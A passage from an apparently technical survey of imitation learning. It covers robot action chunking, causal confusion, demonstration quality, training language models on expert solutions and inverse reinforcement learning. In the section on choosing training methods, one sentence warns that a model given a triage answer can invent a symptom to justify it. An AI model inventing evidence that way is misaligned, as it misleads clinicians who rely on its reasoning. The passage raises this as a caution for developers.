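In practice, chunking may work for other reasons too. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested chunking on 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Policies that chose one action at a time from the current view succeeded 68.9% of the time, and chunked policies 89.2%. But policies that chose one action at a time from a view several steps old did even better, at 94.0%. The older view reflects fewer of the learner's accumulated errors,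 so it looks more like the expert's data.

Earlier views also help a policy imitate human habits such as pausing. People opening a drawer paused for several steps when they reached the handle, perhaps to check their grip. The view hardly changed during this time, so a policy using only the current view could not distinguish the start of the pause from the end. It gave some probability to waiting and some to moving, and often went off course at that point.

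A fixed delay did not match chunking on every task. When the robot had to assemble a frame and hang a tool on it, it succeeded 75.2% of the time with chunking and 51.6% with the best fixed delay. With a delay chosen at random at every step, it succeeded 71.8% of the time. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that chunking also works like a vote among several predictors, each using a view from a different moment.

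Another approach divides continuous actions into bins, so that a robot model can predict them the way a language model predicts words. This introduces a rounding error that more demonstrations don't remove. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, showed that this error grows only polynomially with the length of the task if the system is stable and the policy doesn't change abruptly between similar situations.

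### When the record hides the reason

Robot recordings can leave out what the expert responded to. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) describes an operator who closes a robot's gripper after looking at it from the side, but the recording contains only a front view in which the gripper is hidden. In the training data, the gripper closes for no visible reason. The simplest remedy is to record the side view.

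Too much information can also mislead a learner. For example, a car may have a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In recordings of the driver, the light predicts braking almost perfectly, so a model may learn to brake when the light is on and ignore the pedestrian ahead. The model would score very well on more recordings of the same driver, but on the road it would not brake, because the light comes on only once the car is braking. Researchers call it causal confusion when a learner mistakes a side effect of an action for its cause. DAgger can correct this because the expert would label situations in which the light is off but the car should brake.

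Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, describe a case in which the data omit something the expert knew and contain noise the expert didn't know about. Airline staff set fares knowing about holidays and special events that are missing from the data. The final fares also vary with operating costs, which the staff don't know when they choose their profit margin.

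To see the problem, suppose the staff aim for a fare of 100 dollars in ordinary weeks and 150 in holiday weeks. Costs then add or subtract 10 dollars, and four times out of five the adjustment is the same as the week before. Last week's fare was 160, and the holiday season is still on. A model with access to past fares can work out that it must be a holiday, which recovers something the staff knew. But behaviour cloning also learns that high costs tend to persist, and it predicts

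$$0.8 \times 160 + 0.2 \times 140 = 156$$

although the staff are aiming for 150. When the model starts setting fares, its own overcharging becomes part of the history it uses for the next one.

Shao and colleagues separate the two influences by relying on older history. They assume that cost adjustments $k$ or more weeks apart are unrelated. They then look for a policy $\pi$ that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[a_t - \pi(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}\right] = 0$$

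where $a_t$ is the fare in week $t$ and $h_t$ is the history up to that week. In other words, the policy's fares must be right on average given only what had happened by $k$ weeks earlier. The old fares still carry information about the season but none about this week's costs, so the cost adjustments average out to zero. In practice, one model learns to simulate the recent history and the current fare from the older history, and the policy then trains on these simulations.

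The method outperformed earlier ones in a simplified ticket simulation and in simulated robot tasks, but its assumptions are demanding. The noise must simply add to the expert's action, and the developer must know roughly how long it lasts. If $k$ is too small, the old history is still correlated with the noise, and if it is too large, the old history predicts little about the present. Long histories are also difficult to use with limited data, and Lazzati and colleagues say that robot policies that use them typically perform very poorly.

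Learning from sales instead of the staff's decisions would not avoid the problem. In the doctoral thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) points out that fares and sales both rise during holidays. A program without holiday data may infer that higher fares increase sales.

### What makes a robot demonstration useful

Roboticists have the most experience with step-by-step demonstrations, which people usually give by controlling a robot remotely. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* recommends recording everything the operator relies on, avoiding unnecessary movement and keeping the data consistent. A delay in the controls can make an operator wobble or overcorrect, and behaviour cloning trains the model to copy each wobble. If the camera and robot clocks differ by a few frames, the model learns to act slightly too early or too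 late.

*How to Train Your Robots?* (2025) measured consistency by calculating how much the demonstrators' actions varied across similar robot positions. The study compared guiding the robot's arm by hand with steering it through virtual-reality controllers. Mixing data from the two methods improved either the consistency of the actions or the variety of situations, and policies trained on the mixture did better than those trained on data from one method alone.

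Even a small proportion of poor demonstrations can disproportionately damage a pretrained robot policy during fine-tuning, according to *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026). The researchers collected demonstrations of a simple household task from older adults at a retirement facility, and filtering out the poor ones improved the trained policy. However, filtering can also reduce the variety of strategies in the data, because untrained people use a wider range of them than experts do.

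The learner must also be able to make the recorded movements. A person's hand and a robot's gripper differ too much for the robot to copy the hand's exact path. *EgoLAP* (Zha, Grover and colleagues, 2026) therefore translates both kinds of movement into short descriptions, such as "move forward 5 cm" and "close gripper", so that a model can learn from videos of people.

Even clean, consistent demonstrations usually lack examples of recovering from mistakes. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations, and found that only 3.68% of the episodes showed the robot returning to an earlier position to try again. Skilled operators seldom need to do this, so a policy trained on their demonstrations has few examples to learn from. Adding recoveries is compatible with the advice to avoid unnecessary movement, because a recovery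 teaches the policy a sensible action for an unfamiliar situation, whereas a wobble caused by slow controls teaches it a conflicting action for a familiar one.

### Correcting a robot while it works

Most current systems avoid DAgger's awkward labelling by having an expert watch the robot work by itself and take the controls when something is about to go wrong. The developer then adds the expert's actions to the training data. Taking over feels more natural than labelling and prevents some accidents, but it produces data only about mistakes that the expert notices.

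Hu and colleagues found that the results depend on what the person does after taking over. Operators normally finish the step from the bad position. In RaC, they must first move the robot back to a familiar position and then complete the step, after which the run ends. An expert trying to do the job well would often avoid going back because it undoes progress. But going back is easier to learn than finishing from an awkward position, and it gives the robot another try. If a robot gets a hanger into a collar on 60% of attempts and can always return to the start, it will succeed within three attempts about 94% of the time.

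With five hours of data, RaC's robot hung up a shirt in 78.3% of 60 trials. An earlier system, ALOHA Unleashed, needed about 89 hours and 5,345 demonstrations to reach 75.0% on a similar task. Sixty trials are too few to tell these success rates apart, but RaC needed far less data collection time. Some of that gap may come from differences between the robots and the test conditions. RaC also consistently beat ordinary takeovers on the same robot, which is the fairer comparison.

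Human corrections can make a policy reliable without making it fast. In *PathTime-VLA* (2026), a robot trained with behaviour cloning and human corrections succeeded in 57 of 60 trials across three tasks. The corrections helped most at the step where the robot usually got stuck. Further training with reinforcement learning raised this only to 58 successes but made successful runs faster.

$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ (Amin, Aniceto et al., 2025), a paper from the company Physical Intelligence named after its robot model, combines demonstrations and expert takeovers with the robot's own attempts. People record whether each attempt succeeded, and a second model learns to predict how far the robot is from finishing the job. An action counts as good if it leaves the robot closer to finishing than that model predicted. The robot's policy then trains on all the data, with each action tagged as good or bad,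 and the tag is set to "good" when the robot is working. The policy can therefore learn from failed attempts, whereas plain behaviour cloning would copy them.

On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the number of jobs the robot completed per hour and roughly halved its failures. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

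## Teaching language models from expert-written solutions

A language model can get worse at mathematics after training on correct solutions written by skilled people. Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on human solutions to 417 competition problems that it had failed to solve. The model then did better on those problems but worse on new ones. An expert writes a solution after solving the problem, for a reader who can fill in the gaps, so it doesn't show the expert at work as a recording of a driver's steering does.

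### Why a correct solution can be a poor target

Experts writing solutions leave out steps that seem obvious, much as surgeons do when they teach aloud, and they also leave out failed attempts. Suppose a solution contains "Solving the quadratic, we get x = 17". A reader can work through the algebra on paper, but SFT raises the probability of "17" straight after "we get", with no working in between. A language model can do only a limited amount of calculation per token, so it normally writes out intermediate steps and builds on them. Training on this sentence teaches it to state a result where it would otherwise have worked it out. It can memorise the answer to this problem, but on a new one it may state a number just as readily, and often a wrong one.

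The expert-written solution is also out of distribution, meaning it is unlike the text the model would produce itself. A model trained to reason writes a long reasoning trace before its answer, in which it checks its work and changes direction. Human solutions rarely include these steps.

An obvious remedy is to ask experts to write down their false starts too. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) tried this in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*. Former competition contestants wrote detailed solutions to 50 problems. The second version of these solutions added marked phases, including "But wait..." for a mistake, and the third added simple special cases. The researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on each version and tested it on 256 competition problems.

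| Training data | Average length in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (20 model-written traces in the prompt) | – | 5.4% |
| Human solutions, first version | 2,679 | 5.5% |
| Human solutions, second version | 2,840 | 5.0% |
| Human solutions, third version | 3,088 | 3.9% |
| Human solutions, fourth version | 3,171 | 4.5% |
| Traces from a reasoning model, same 50 problems | 3,444 | 19.3% |

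Length can't explain much of the gap. While preparing the fourth version, the researchers noticed that human authors, who already know the answer, tend to state a conclusion before the steps that support it. A model's trace might instead show that angle A equals angle B, then that B equals C, and then that the triangle is equilateral. Accuracy still stayed low, and the researchers could not say exactly what the human solutions lacked.

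Model-written traces can also be a poor match for the model being trained. *Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of training four reasoning models on the same 1,000 worked traces. Three of the models had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, which also wrote traces for this set, and their average scores rose by 2.7 to 5.6 points. The fourth, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, had been trained differently, and its score fell from 59.3 to 51.4. It also started as the strongest of the four, so it may have had less to learn from these traces.

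### Wrong answers in a familiar style

If style matters this much, a model might learn more from a wrong solution in a familiar style than from a right one in an unfamiliar style. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tested this. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote solutions to mathematics problems. The researchers sorted these by whether the final answer was right, then fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on each set. On grade-school problems, the smaller model scored 29% after training on correct human solutions, 38% on model solutions with right answers, and 40% on model solutions with wrong answers. On competition problems, the scores were 17%, 23% and 19%.

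A solution can be mostly sound even when its final answer is wrong. The researchers read ten of the larger model's wrong solutions, and six had only minor problems. Of ten solutions with right answers, four were fundamentally flawed. In one, the model counted some combinations of school courses twice and reached the right total by luck.

A model can learn from solutions that contain some errors, but too many errors lower its accuracy. When the researchers mixed in solutions that were flawed throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas, accuracy on the competition problems fell to 18% with a quarter of the data flawed, 14% with half and 8% with all of it. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the player must reach an exact target number by arithmetic, training on solutions with right answers led to 36% accuracy, compared with 16% for solutions with wrong answers.

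The larger model's solutions may have been better teaching material for reasons other than style, such as spelling out more steps. The researchers helped separate these explanations by asking the larger model to paraphrase the human solutions without adding any detail. Training on the paraphrases raised the small model's score on competition problems from 17% to 20%. A 9-billion-parameter model's score rose from 30% to 37%, higher than with any other training set. This is the most useful result for a developer who has already paid for correct human solutions, because paraphrasing keeps the expert's content. However, all the models in the study were small, and larger ones may respond differently.

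### When the reasoning disappears

Many professional datasets contain only questions and finished answers. A reasoning model trained on them may stop writing a reasoning trace because the training examples have none. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four open reasoning models on chemistry questions whose answers included an explanation but no separate trace. In two of the models, the share of chemistry responses with a complete trace fell to 0% while accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have missed the problem.

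The chemistry training hurt performance on other tasks. Afterwards, one of these models, Qwen3-8B, wrote a complete trace for only 60% of grade-school mathematics problems. It got 98% of those problems right but only 80% of all the problems, which implies that it got about half of the rest right. The model could apparently still reason but did so less often, unless it wrote complete traces mainly for the easier problems.

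A simple remedy is to leave the empty trace out of the loss, so that training doesn't reward the model for skipping its reasoning. This preserved many more traces in three of the four models. The other remedy is to add traces from another model. With traces from GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B reached 55% on chemistry, compared with 44–47% under the first remedy. But the added traces hurt Olmo-3-7B, which then produced complete reasoning on only 22% of the grade-school problems.

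The model being trained can also write the missing reasoning itself. *Weasel* (2026), a method for training agents that use websites, keeps the expert's actions and has the model write a plausible reason for each one. The model then trains on the expert's actions with reasoning in its own style.

### Letting the model rewrite the solution

Mendes and colleagues applied the same idea to whole solutions, using two datasets. The first was 417 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed to solve in 32 attempts, with solutions from an online community. The second was 669 Olympiad proof problems, with solutions by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A proof has no final answer for a program to check, so RL with an automatic check can't use the second set.

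In the first of the method's two stages, a frozen copy of the model receives the problem and the expert's solution, and is told to solve the problem as if for the first time and derive every result. On the AIME problems, the rewritten solutions were about four times as long as the originals. For example, where an expert had assumed that an angle was acute, the rewritten version explained why.

Reasoning models needed a different procedure because, when shown a solution, they kept referring to it and checked their own work less. One copy of the model proposes each token without seeing the solution. A second copy, which sees the solution, accepts the token if it assigns it a probability of at least 0.8, and otherwise picks a different one. The resulting trace follows the expert's solution while keeping most of the model's usual reasoning habits.

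Rewriting introduces a new fault. A copy that knows the next result may force its way there instead of deriving it. In one case, it ignored the irrational part of an expression so that the answer came out right. The second stage discourages the learner from imitating such jumps by using another frozen copy, which sees only a list of numbers and expressions from the expert's solution, plus the final answer if there is one. With no argument to follow, this copy tends to leap from one result to the next. At each position in the rewritten solution, training lowers

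$$D_{\text{KL}}\left(M_\theta \,\|\, M_{\text{T}}\right) - \gamma\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(M_\theta \,\|\, M_{\text{NR}}\right)$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. $M_\theta$ is the learner, which sees only the problem, $M_{\text{T}}$ is the copy with the full solution, and $M_{\text{NR}}$ is the copy with only the results. The researchers set $\gamma$ to 0.1. Suppose there are two ways to continue: derive the next result or jump to it. If the copy with the full solution gives the jump a probability of 0.4 and the copy with only the results gives it 0.9, the loss is lowest when the learner gives it 0.33. Plain imitation would have taught it 0.4.

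The researchers measured success mainly by pass@128. In general, pass@$k$ is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If a model makes $n$ attempts and $c$ are correct, the estimate for that problem is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With 4 correct attempts out of 128, pass@1 is 3%, pass@8 is 23% and pass@128 is 100%. The table gives pass@1 followed by pass@128 for the model that trained on the AIME problems.

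| Training | AIME 2024 and 2025 | BeyondAIME | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8% / 51.7% | 4.1% / 41.0% | 6.8% / 33.5% |
| RL on the same 417 problems | 9.0% / 53.3% | 4.2% / 40.0% | 7.7% / 32.8% |
| RL on more than 40,000 other problems | 12.0% / 41.7% | 4.9% / 27.0% | 7.7% / 27.8% |
| Rewriting with the two-part loss | 8.8% / 63.3% | 4.3% / 46.0% | 6.4% / 37.8% |

Mendes and colleagues report gains of up to 31% in pass@128 across their models. The largest gain in the table is on AIME, where pass@128 rose by a relative 22%, from 31 to 38 of the 60 problems solved at least once in 128 attempts. The trained model was slightly less accurate than the untrained one on first attempts and did better only with eight or more attempts.

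These gains are therefore useful if a program can pick out the correct attempt, or if the next step is RL, which needs occasional successes to reinforce. They would do little for a triage nurse who reads one piece of advice. When the researchers applied the method to HealthBench's health questions, the overall score stayed at 0.16. Results were more encouraging for the larger reasoning models trained on the Olympiad proofs, which did about as well as before this training while writing half as much.

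It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the experts. Performance fell when the model was given only the final answer and asked to write a justification, which suggests that the experts' solutions mattered. But that comparison used ordinary SFT, so the loss differed too. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, ran a cleaner test of a related method, in which a frozen copy of the model scores each token of the learner's own attempts. Qwen3-1.7B gained 3.1 points when the copy saw a polished solution, 1.8 when it saw no solution, and 1.7 when it saw the answer to a different problem. The polished solution's advantage was not statistically significant after correction for testing six kinds of reference. In a second model, a full reasoning trace added 2 points at one stage of training, but by the end the model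 had fallen below its starting level with or without the trace.

### Rewarding one expert step at a time

Even a rewritten solution is a text to copy. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, instead used each step of a solution to calculate a reward. Their method, SRL, works as follows:

1. The developer splits a solution into steps.
2. The model receives the problem and the expert's steps so far, reasons in its own words, and writes the next step.
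3. A program compares the model's step with the expert's and ignores the reasoning before it.
4. RL makes the attempts with higher scores more likely.

The score is $2M/T$, where $M$ is the number of matching elements and $T$ is the total number in both steps. A score of 1 means the two steps are identical. Attempts at a step usually differ in how closely they resemble the expert's, so the model has something to learn from even if it never solves the whole problem. Skipped steps should also do less harm than in SFT, because the model can fill the gap in its own reasoning.

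The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 hard problems and averaged its scores on four mathematics benchmarks. The model scored 24.6% before this training. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the score to 16.6%, and reinforcement learning (RL) with a reward for correct final answers left it at 24.5%. Supervised reinforcement learning (SRL) raised it to 27.6%, and SRL followed by ordinary RL raised it to 28.3%. SRL reached only 24.7% when the researchers did not discard steps for which all the model's attempts scored about the same. The "expert" was DeepSeek-R1, a model that numbers the steps in its solutions. Someone would have to divide human solutions into steps before using them this way.

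Similarity to the expert is a crude measure of quality. If the expert writes "x = 12/4" and the program compares characters, the wrong step "x = 12/3" scores 0.88, while the correct step "x = 3" scores 0.62. SRL is therefore best suited to work with clear steps and few acceptable ways to write each one, such as commands to a computer. In a test where the model was told which files to edit, a model trained by SRL fixed 14.8% of software bugs, compared with 8.4% for one trained by SFT and 5.8% for the original model. SRL is less suitable for a legal argument that could take several equally good routes. Another approach is to infer from the demonstrations what the expert was trying to achieve, and reward that.

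### Mixing imitation with reinforcement learning

The evidence on running SFT before RL is mixed. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that SFT on long reasoning traces made later RL more effective than SFT on short ones did. But when Deng and colleagues ran SFT on DeepSeek-R1's finished solutions before RL, the average score was 17.4%, compared with 24.5% for RL alone. SFT seems to help when the examples show the kind of reasoning that RL will later reward, and to hurt when they replace that reasoning with a summary.

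CHORD, which Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba developed after seeing accuracy drop early in SFT, does both at once:

$$L = (1-\mu)\,L_{\text{RL}} + \mu\,L_{\text{SFT}}$$

The weight $\mu$ starts high and falls during training, so the model first imitates the expert and then learns increasingly from its own attempts. With this change alone, the model still picked up the expert's long-winded style, so the researchers also multiplied the SFT loss for each expert token by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. This factor is highest at $p = 0.5$ and close to zero when $p$ is near 0 or 1.

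The CHORD paper reports that its method did better than SFT followed by RL. But its token weighting treats unfamiliar style and unfamiliar knowledge the same way. If a triage model gives "ECG" a probability of 0.02 after "Do an", that token gets a weight of about 0.02, compared with a maximum of 0.25, so the most important word in the nurse's advice would have very little influence on training. Mixing SFT with RL is a good choice when the model already knows most of what it needs, its answers can be checked automatically, and the demonstrations mainly show better ways to use that knowledge.

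### The case for dropping demonstrations

The strongest historical argument against training on demonstrations comes from the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero (2017), started from random play with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. After three days, it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. A similar network that DeepMind trained on human games predicted professional players' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but played worse.

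The Chinese company DeepSeek took a similar approach to reasoning with DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025). It started with a model that had only learned to predict text and trained it by RL, rewarding correct answers and the right format. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from about 16% to more than 70%. It also learned to write longer traces and recheck its work, although the RL training included no examples of this. Supporters of this approach conclude that demonstrations are expensive, tie a model to human methods, and may not suit the way it reasons.

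DeepSeek soon went back to using demonstrations because R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed languages. It began training R1-Zero's successor, DeepSeek-R1, with SFT on a few thousand long examples. R1's traces then became demonstrations for many smaller models. Even R1-Zero had seen a great deal of human reasoning before RL began, unlike AlphaGo Zero. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* concludes that skills such as trying alternatives and checking for errors are already present in models that have only learned to predict text.

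In Go, unlike in most professional work, a program can also play against itself, so its opponent always matches its strength. The program wins about half its games, so it always has something to learn from. A mathematics problem doesn't get easier for a weak model. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and gets 32 attempts each time the problem comes up, the chance that any succeeds is only 0.3%. The rest of the time, every attempt scores zero and the model learns nothing from RL. This is common in practice. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) ran a 4-billion-parameter model on a widely used training set, and it solved fewer than half of the problems even once in 32 attempts at each.

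They first tried to solve this without expert help. Rewarding the model for more varied output made its text increasingly random but didn't help it solve hard problems. Adding easier problems made things worse, because training concentrated on the problems where the model was already earning reward.

Training did work when the prompt included the opening of a human solution and asked the model to continue from there. RL then trained the model only on the text it wrote itself. Some prompts left out the opening, and the model got better at solving the same problems without help. It solved 10% more of the hard problems than with ordinary RL. On competition benchmarks, its first-attempt accuracy reached as much as 58%, up from 48% before training.

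*InT* (2026) has the model compare its own failed attempt with an expert's solution and propose a correction at the point where the attempt went wrong. This worked better than giving hints at the start. The corrections were much weaker when the model didn't have the solution.

Models can become dependent on guidance, though. Mendes and colleagues tried another method that gives hints during RL, and the model's pass@128 on AIME was 46.7%, lower than before this training and lower than with ordinary RL. They think the model learned to rely on hints, which were missing from the test.

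### Choosing between copying, rewriting and RL

A developer with a set of expert solutions could choose among these methods as follows:

1. **Find out what the model can already do.** Set some tasks aside for testing, then run the untrained model about 32 times on each of the others. If no automatic check exists, have experts grade a sample.
2. **If an automatic check exists and the model sometimes succeeds, use RL.** The solutions are not needed as targets.
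3. **If a check exists but the model never succeeds, use the solutions as guidance.** Put the opening of a solution in some of the prompts, or use SRL if the work divides into clear steps. Include prompts without help, so that the model doesn't come to depend on it.
4. **If no check exists, let the model rewrite the solutions.** Have an expert read a sample of the results for steps that reach the right conclusion without justifying it.
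5. **Copy a solution directly only if its wording is what users need,** as with a standard letter, or if the model has no reasoning habits to lose. A useful warning sign is the average loss per token before training. In *Shape of Thought*, this was 0.86 on the human solutions and 0.57 on the model-written ones with right answers. A gap like that suggests rewriting first.
6. **Run a small trial with a control.** Train a second model in the same way but without the expert solutions, then compare the two on the test tasks. Check first-attempt accuracy, how often each model still writes a complete reasoning trace, and performance on unrelated work.

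The fourth step applies to the triage model because no program can check advice about a patient. The hospital could keep the senior nurse's advice word for word as the final answer and have the model write the reasoning that leads to it. A nurse should then read some of that reasoning, since a model given the answer "urgency 2" can invent a symptom to justify it.

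## Inferring the expert's goals from demonstrations

A driver who takes a bend at 40 miles an hour on a dry road will slow down on ice. A model trained by behaviour cloning on dry-road recordings has only the dry-road speed to copy. If it had learned how the driver weighs speed against the risk of skidding, it could work out a sensible speed for ice. Inverse reinforcement learning (RL) tries to infer this trade-off by looking for a reward that would make the expert's actions sensible, whereas ordinary RL starts with a reward and looks for good actions. The developer can then train a policy on the inferred reward, including in conditions the expert never demonstrated.

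Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem of inferring a reward function from an expert's behavior in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). In *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng use driving to show why this is useful. A driver balances many aims, and it is hard to write down exactly how to trade them off. Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which for a driver might include speed and the distance to the next car.

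### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

A reward that is zero whatever the driver does fits any recording perfectly, because it makes every action optimal. It is useless for training because it rates driving into a wall as highly as what the driver did.

Less extreme cases are ambiguous too. A driver who always takes the motorway rather than the coast road or the ferry shows that she likes the motorway best, but not which of the other two she would choose if the motorway were closed. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward that most clearly separates the expert's behaviour from the alternatives.

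The usual remedy is to assume that experts make mistakes, and that they make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. This model of the expert is called noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality:

$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the expert can expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the expert picks the better action. At $\beta = 0$ the expert chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows the expert comes closer to always choosing the best action. If the driver now takes the coast road occasionally and the ferry almost never, the learner can rank all three routes.

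With two options, the formula gives

$$\beta\,\big(Q(A) - Q(B)\big) = \ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

Suppose an expert picks A over B 73% of the time. Since $\ln(0.73/0.27)$ is about 1, $\beta$ times the difference in value is about 1. If the true $\beta$ is 1, A is worth about one point more than B, but a learner that assumes $\beta = 2$ will infer a difference of only half a point. More data of the same kind won't correct this error, because the choices depend only on the product of $\beta$ and the difference in value.

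A wrong $\beta$ is often harmless because it doesn't change the order in which the inferred reward ranks policies (Skalse and Abate, 2024, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*). Halving every value, for example, leaves the best policy the best. But problems arise if the expert's reliability varies. Suppose a nurse picks A over B 73% of the time when she is tired ($\beta = 1$), and C over D 73% of the time when she is rested ($\beta = 2$). A learner with a single $\beta$ will treat the two preferences as equally strong, although the first is twice as strong as the second. The reward's scale also matters if the developer combines the reward with something else, such as a fixed penalty for drifting from the starting model.

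### When the learner is wrong about the expert

Mistakes about which options the expert had can do more damage. If a nurse leaves a patient in the corridor because no bed is free, a learner that assumes there was a bed will infer that she prefers the corridor. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that in the most extreme case, the learner mistakes the person's choice for the worst one available and moves strongly towards the opposite of the true reward.

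People also make systematic errors, such as giving too little weight to the future. The noisy-rationality model treats these errors as random. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) studied them using simulated people, because nobody knows a real person's true reward well enough to check the learner's inferences. When the learner treated a biased person as noisily rational, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour.

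An expert's bias can help the learner infer her goals if the learner knows about it. In one driving scenario, a far-sighted driver behaves the same way whether or not she cares much about speed. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if she cares about speed and otherwise stays in her lane, so her behaviour reveals her preference. In small, randomly generated problems, seven of eight kinds of irrationality made demonstrators easier to learn from than perfect rationality did, if the bias had the right strength and the learner modelled it correctly. A learner that knew the kind of bias but not its exact strength still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

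Skalse and Abate find that a slightly inaccurate model of the expert can cause a large error in the inferred reward. They measure this error on a scale from 0, where the inferred reward ranks all policies correctly, to 1, where it is the exact reverse of the true reward. The error can reach 0.5 if the learner is even slightly wrong about how much the expert discounts the future or about what the expert's actions lead to.

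For example, suppose the learner assumes that the expert values a reward one step later at 0.98 of its present worth, when the right figure is 0.99. The learner could add a reward of 980 points for entering a certain situation and a penalty of 1,000 points for leaving it one step later. At 0.98 these cancel, so the learned reward fits the expert's behaviour equally well with or without them. At 0.99 the penalty is worth 990 points, so each visit loses 10 points. If the real differences between actions are about 1 point, a policy trained on this reward with the correct figure would choose worse actions to avoid a harmless situation.

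Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also construct small biases that lead to very large errors, but these biases change the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to happen by accident. Under a further condition, they prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_s\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi\right)$$

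where $\theta^*$ holds the numbers that define the true reward and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones. The right-hand side measures how far the assumed behaviour $\tilde\pi$ is from the real behaviour $\pi^*$, and $c$ is a constant that depends on the problem. Halving that distance therefore halves the largest possible error. The condition says roughly that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, better chocolate won't make them switch to vanilla. Simple exceptions exist, but many natural biases satisfied it in their experiments, and small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the reward, including with data from real people.

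Skalse and Abate object that this result assumes only one reward fits the data best, which is rarely true. They also object to measuring error by the distance between the numbers, since rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 are very close but lead to opposite actions. But their own results describe the worst case over a wide range of possible rewards, and they acknowledge that ruling out some rewards in advance may avoid the problem, provided that the true one isn't among them. A developer who allows only a few meaningful features, such as speed and distance, largely rules out an addition like the 980 points. The safest way to use an inferred reward is therefore to train a policy on it and have experts check the policy's behaviour, without relying on the reward as an accurate account of what the expert values.

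### Showing is different from doing

All of these models assume that the expert is simply doing the job, but an expert who knows that a learner is watching may act differently. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of cooking a chicken. A cook teaching a beginner might deliberately wash their hands where the beginner can see, to signal that raw meat is dangerous.

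They tested this with 60 online participants, who moved across a grid of coloured tiles towards a goal. Some colours were safe and others lost them points. Half the participants only had to collect points. The other half were also teaching: they earned extra points if someone who would watch their path did well on a different grid. The first group took efficient routes. The teaching group took detours over several safe colours, and sometimes went back and forth between them to show they were safe. The teaching group returned to a tile 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the first group.

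The researchers modelled a teacher as someone who picks paths according to what an observer would conclude from them:

$$P_{\text{show}}(\text{path} \mid R) \propto P_{\text{observer}}(R \mid \text{path})^{\alpha}$$

where $R$ is the true reward and $\alpha$ measures how strongly the teacher favours informative paths. An ordinary inverse RL program, which assumed that everyone was just doing the task, still recovered the reward more accurately from the teachers' paths. Behaviour cloning would instead have copied the pointless loops. The same demonstration can therefore be better for one method and worse for another, and the teacher has no way of knowing which unless the developer tells them.

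*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) shows why it can be risky for a learner to always assume that the expert is teaching. Suppose a robot has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed, and initially thinks the chances are even. If grass is forbidden, everyone uses the pavement. If it is allowed, someone who is just walking somewhere uses the grass half the time, but a teacher always uses it. The robot sees a person on the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is just walking, lowers the probability that grass is allowed from 1/2 to 1/3. A pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, lowers it to zero. If the person was just walking, the pedagogic robot may now be certain that grass is forbidden when it is actually allowed.

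Milli and Dragan prove that the four combinations of person and robot always rank in the same order, from best to worst:

1. A teacher with a pedagogic robot
2. A teacher with a literal robot
3. A person just doing the task, with a literal robot
4. A person just doing the task, with a pedagogic robot

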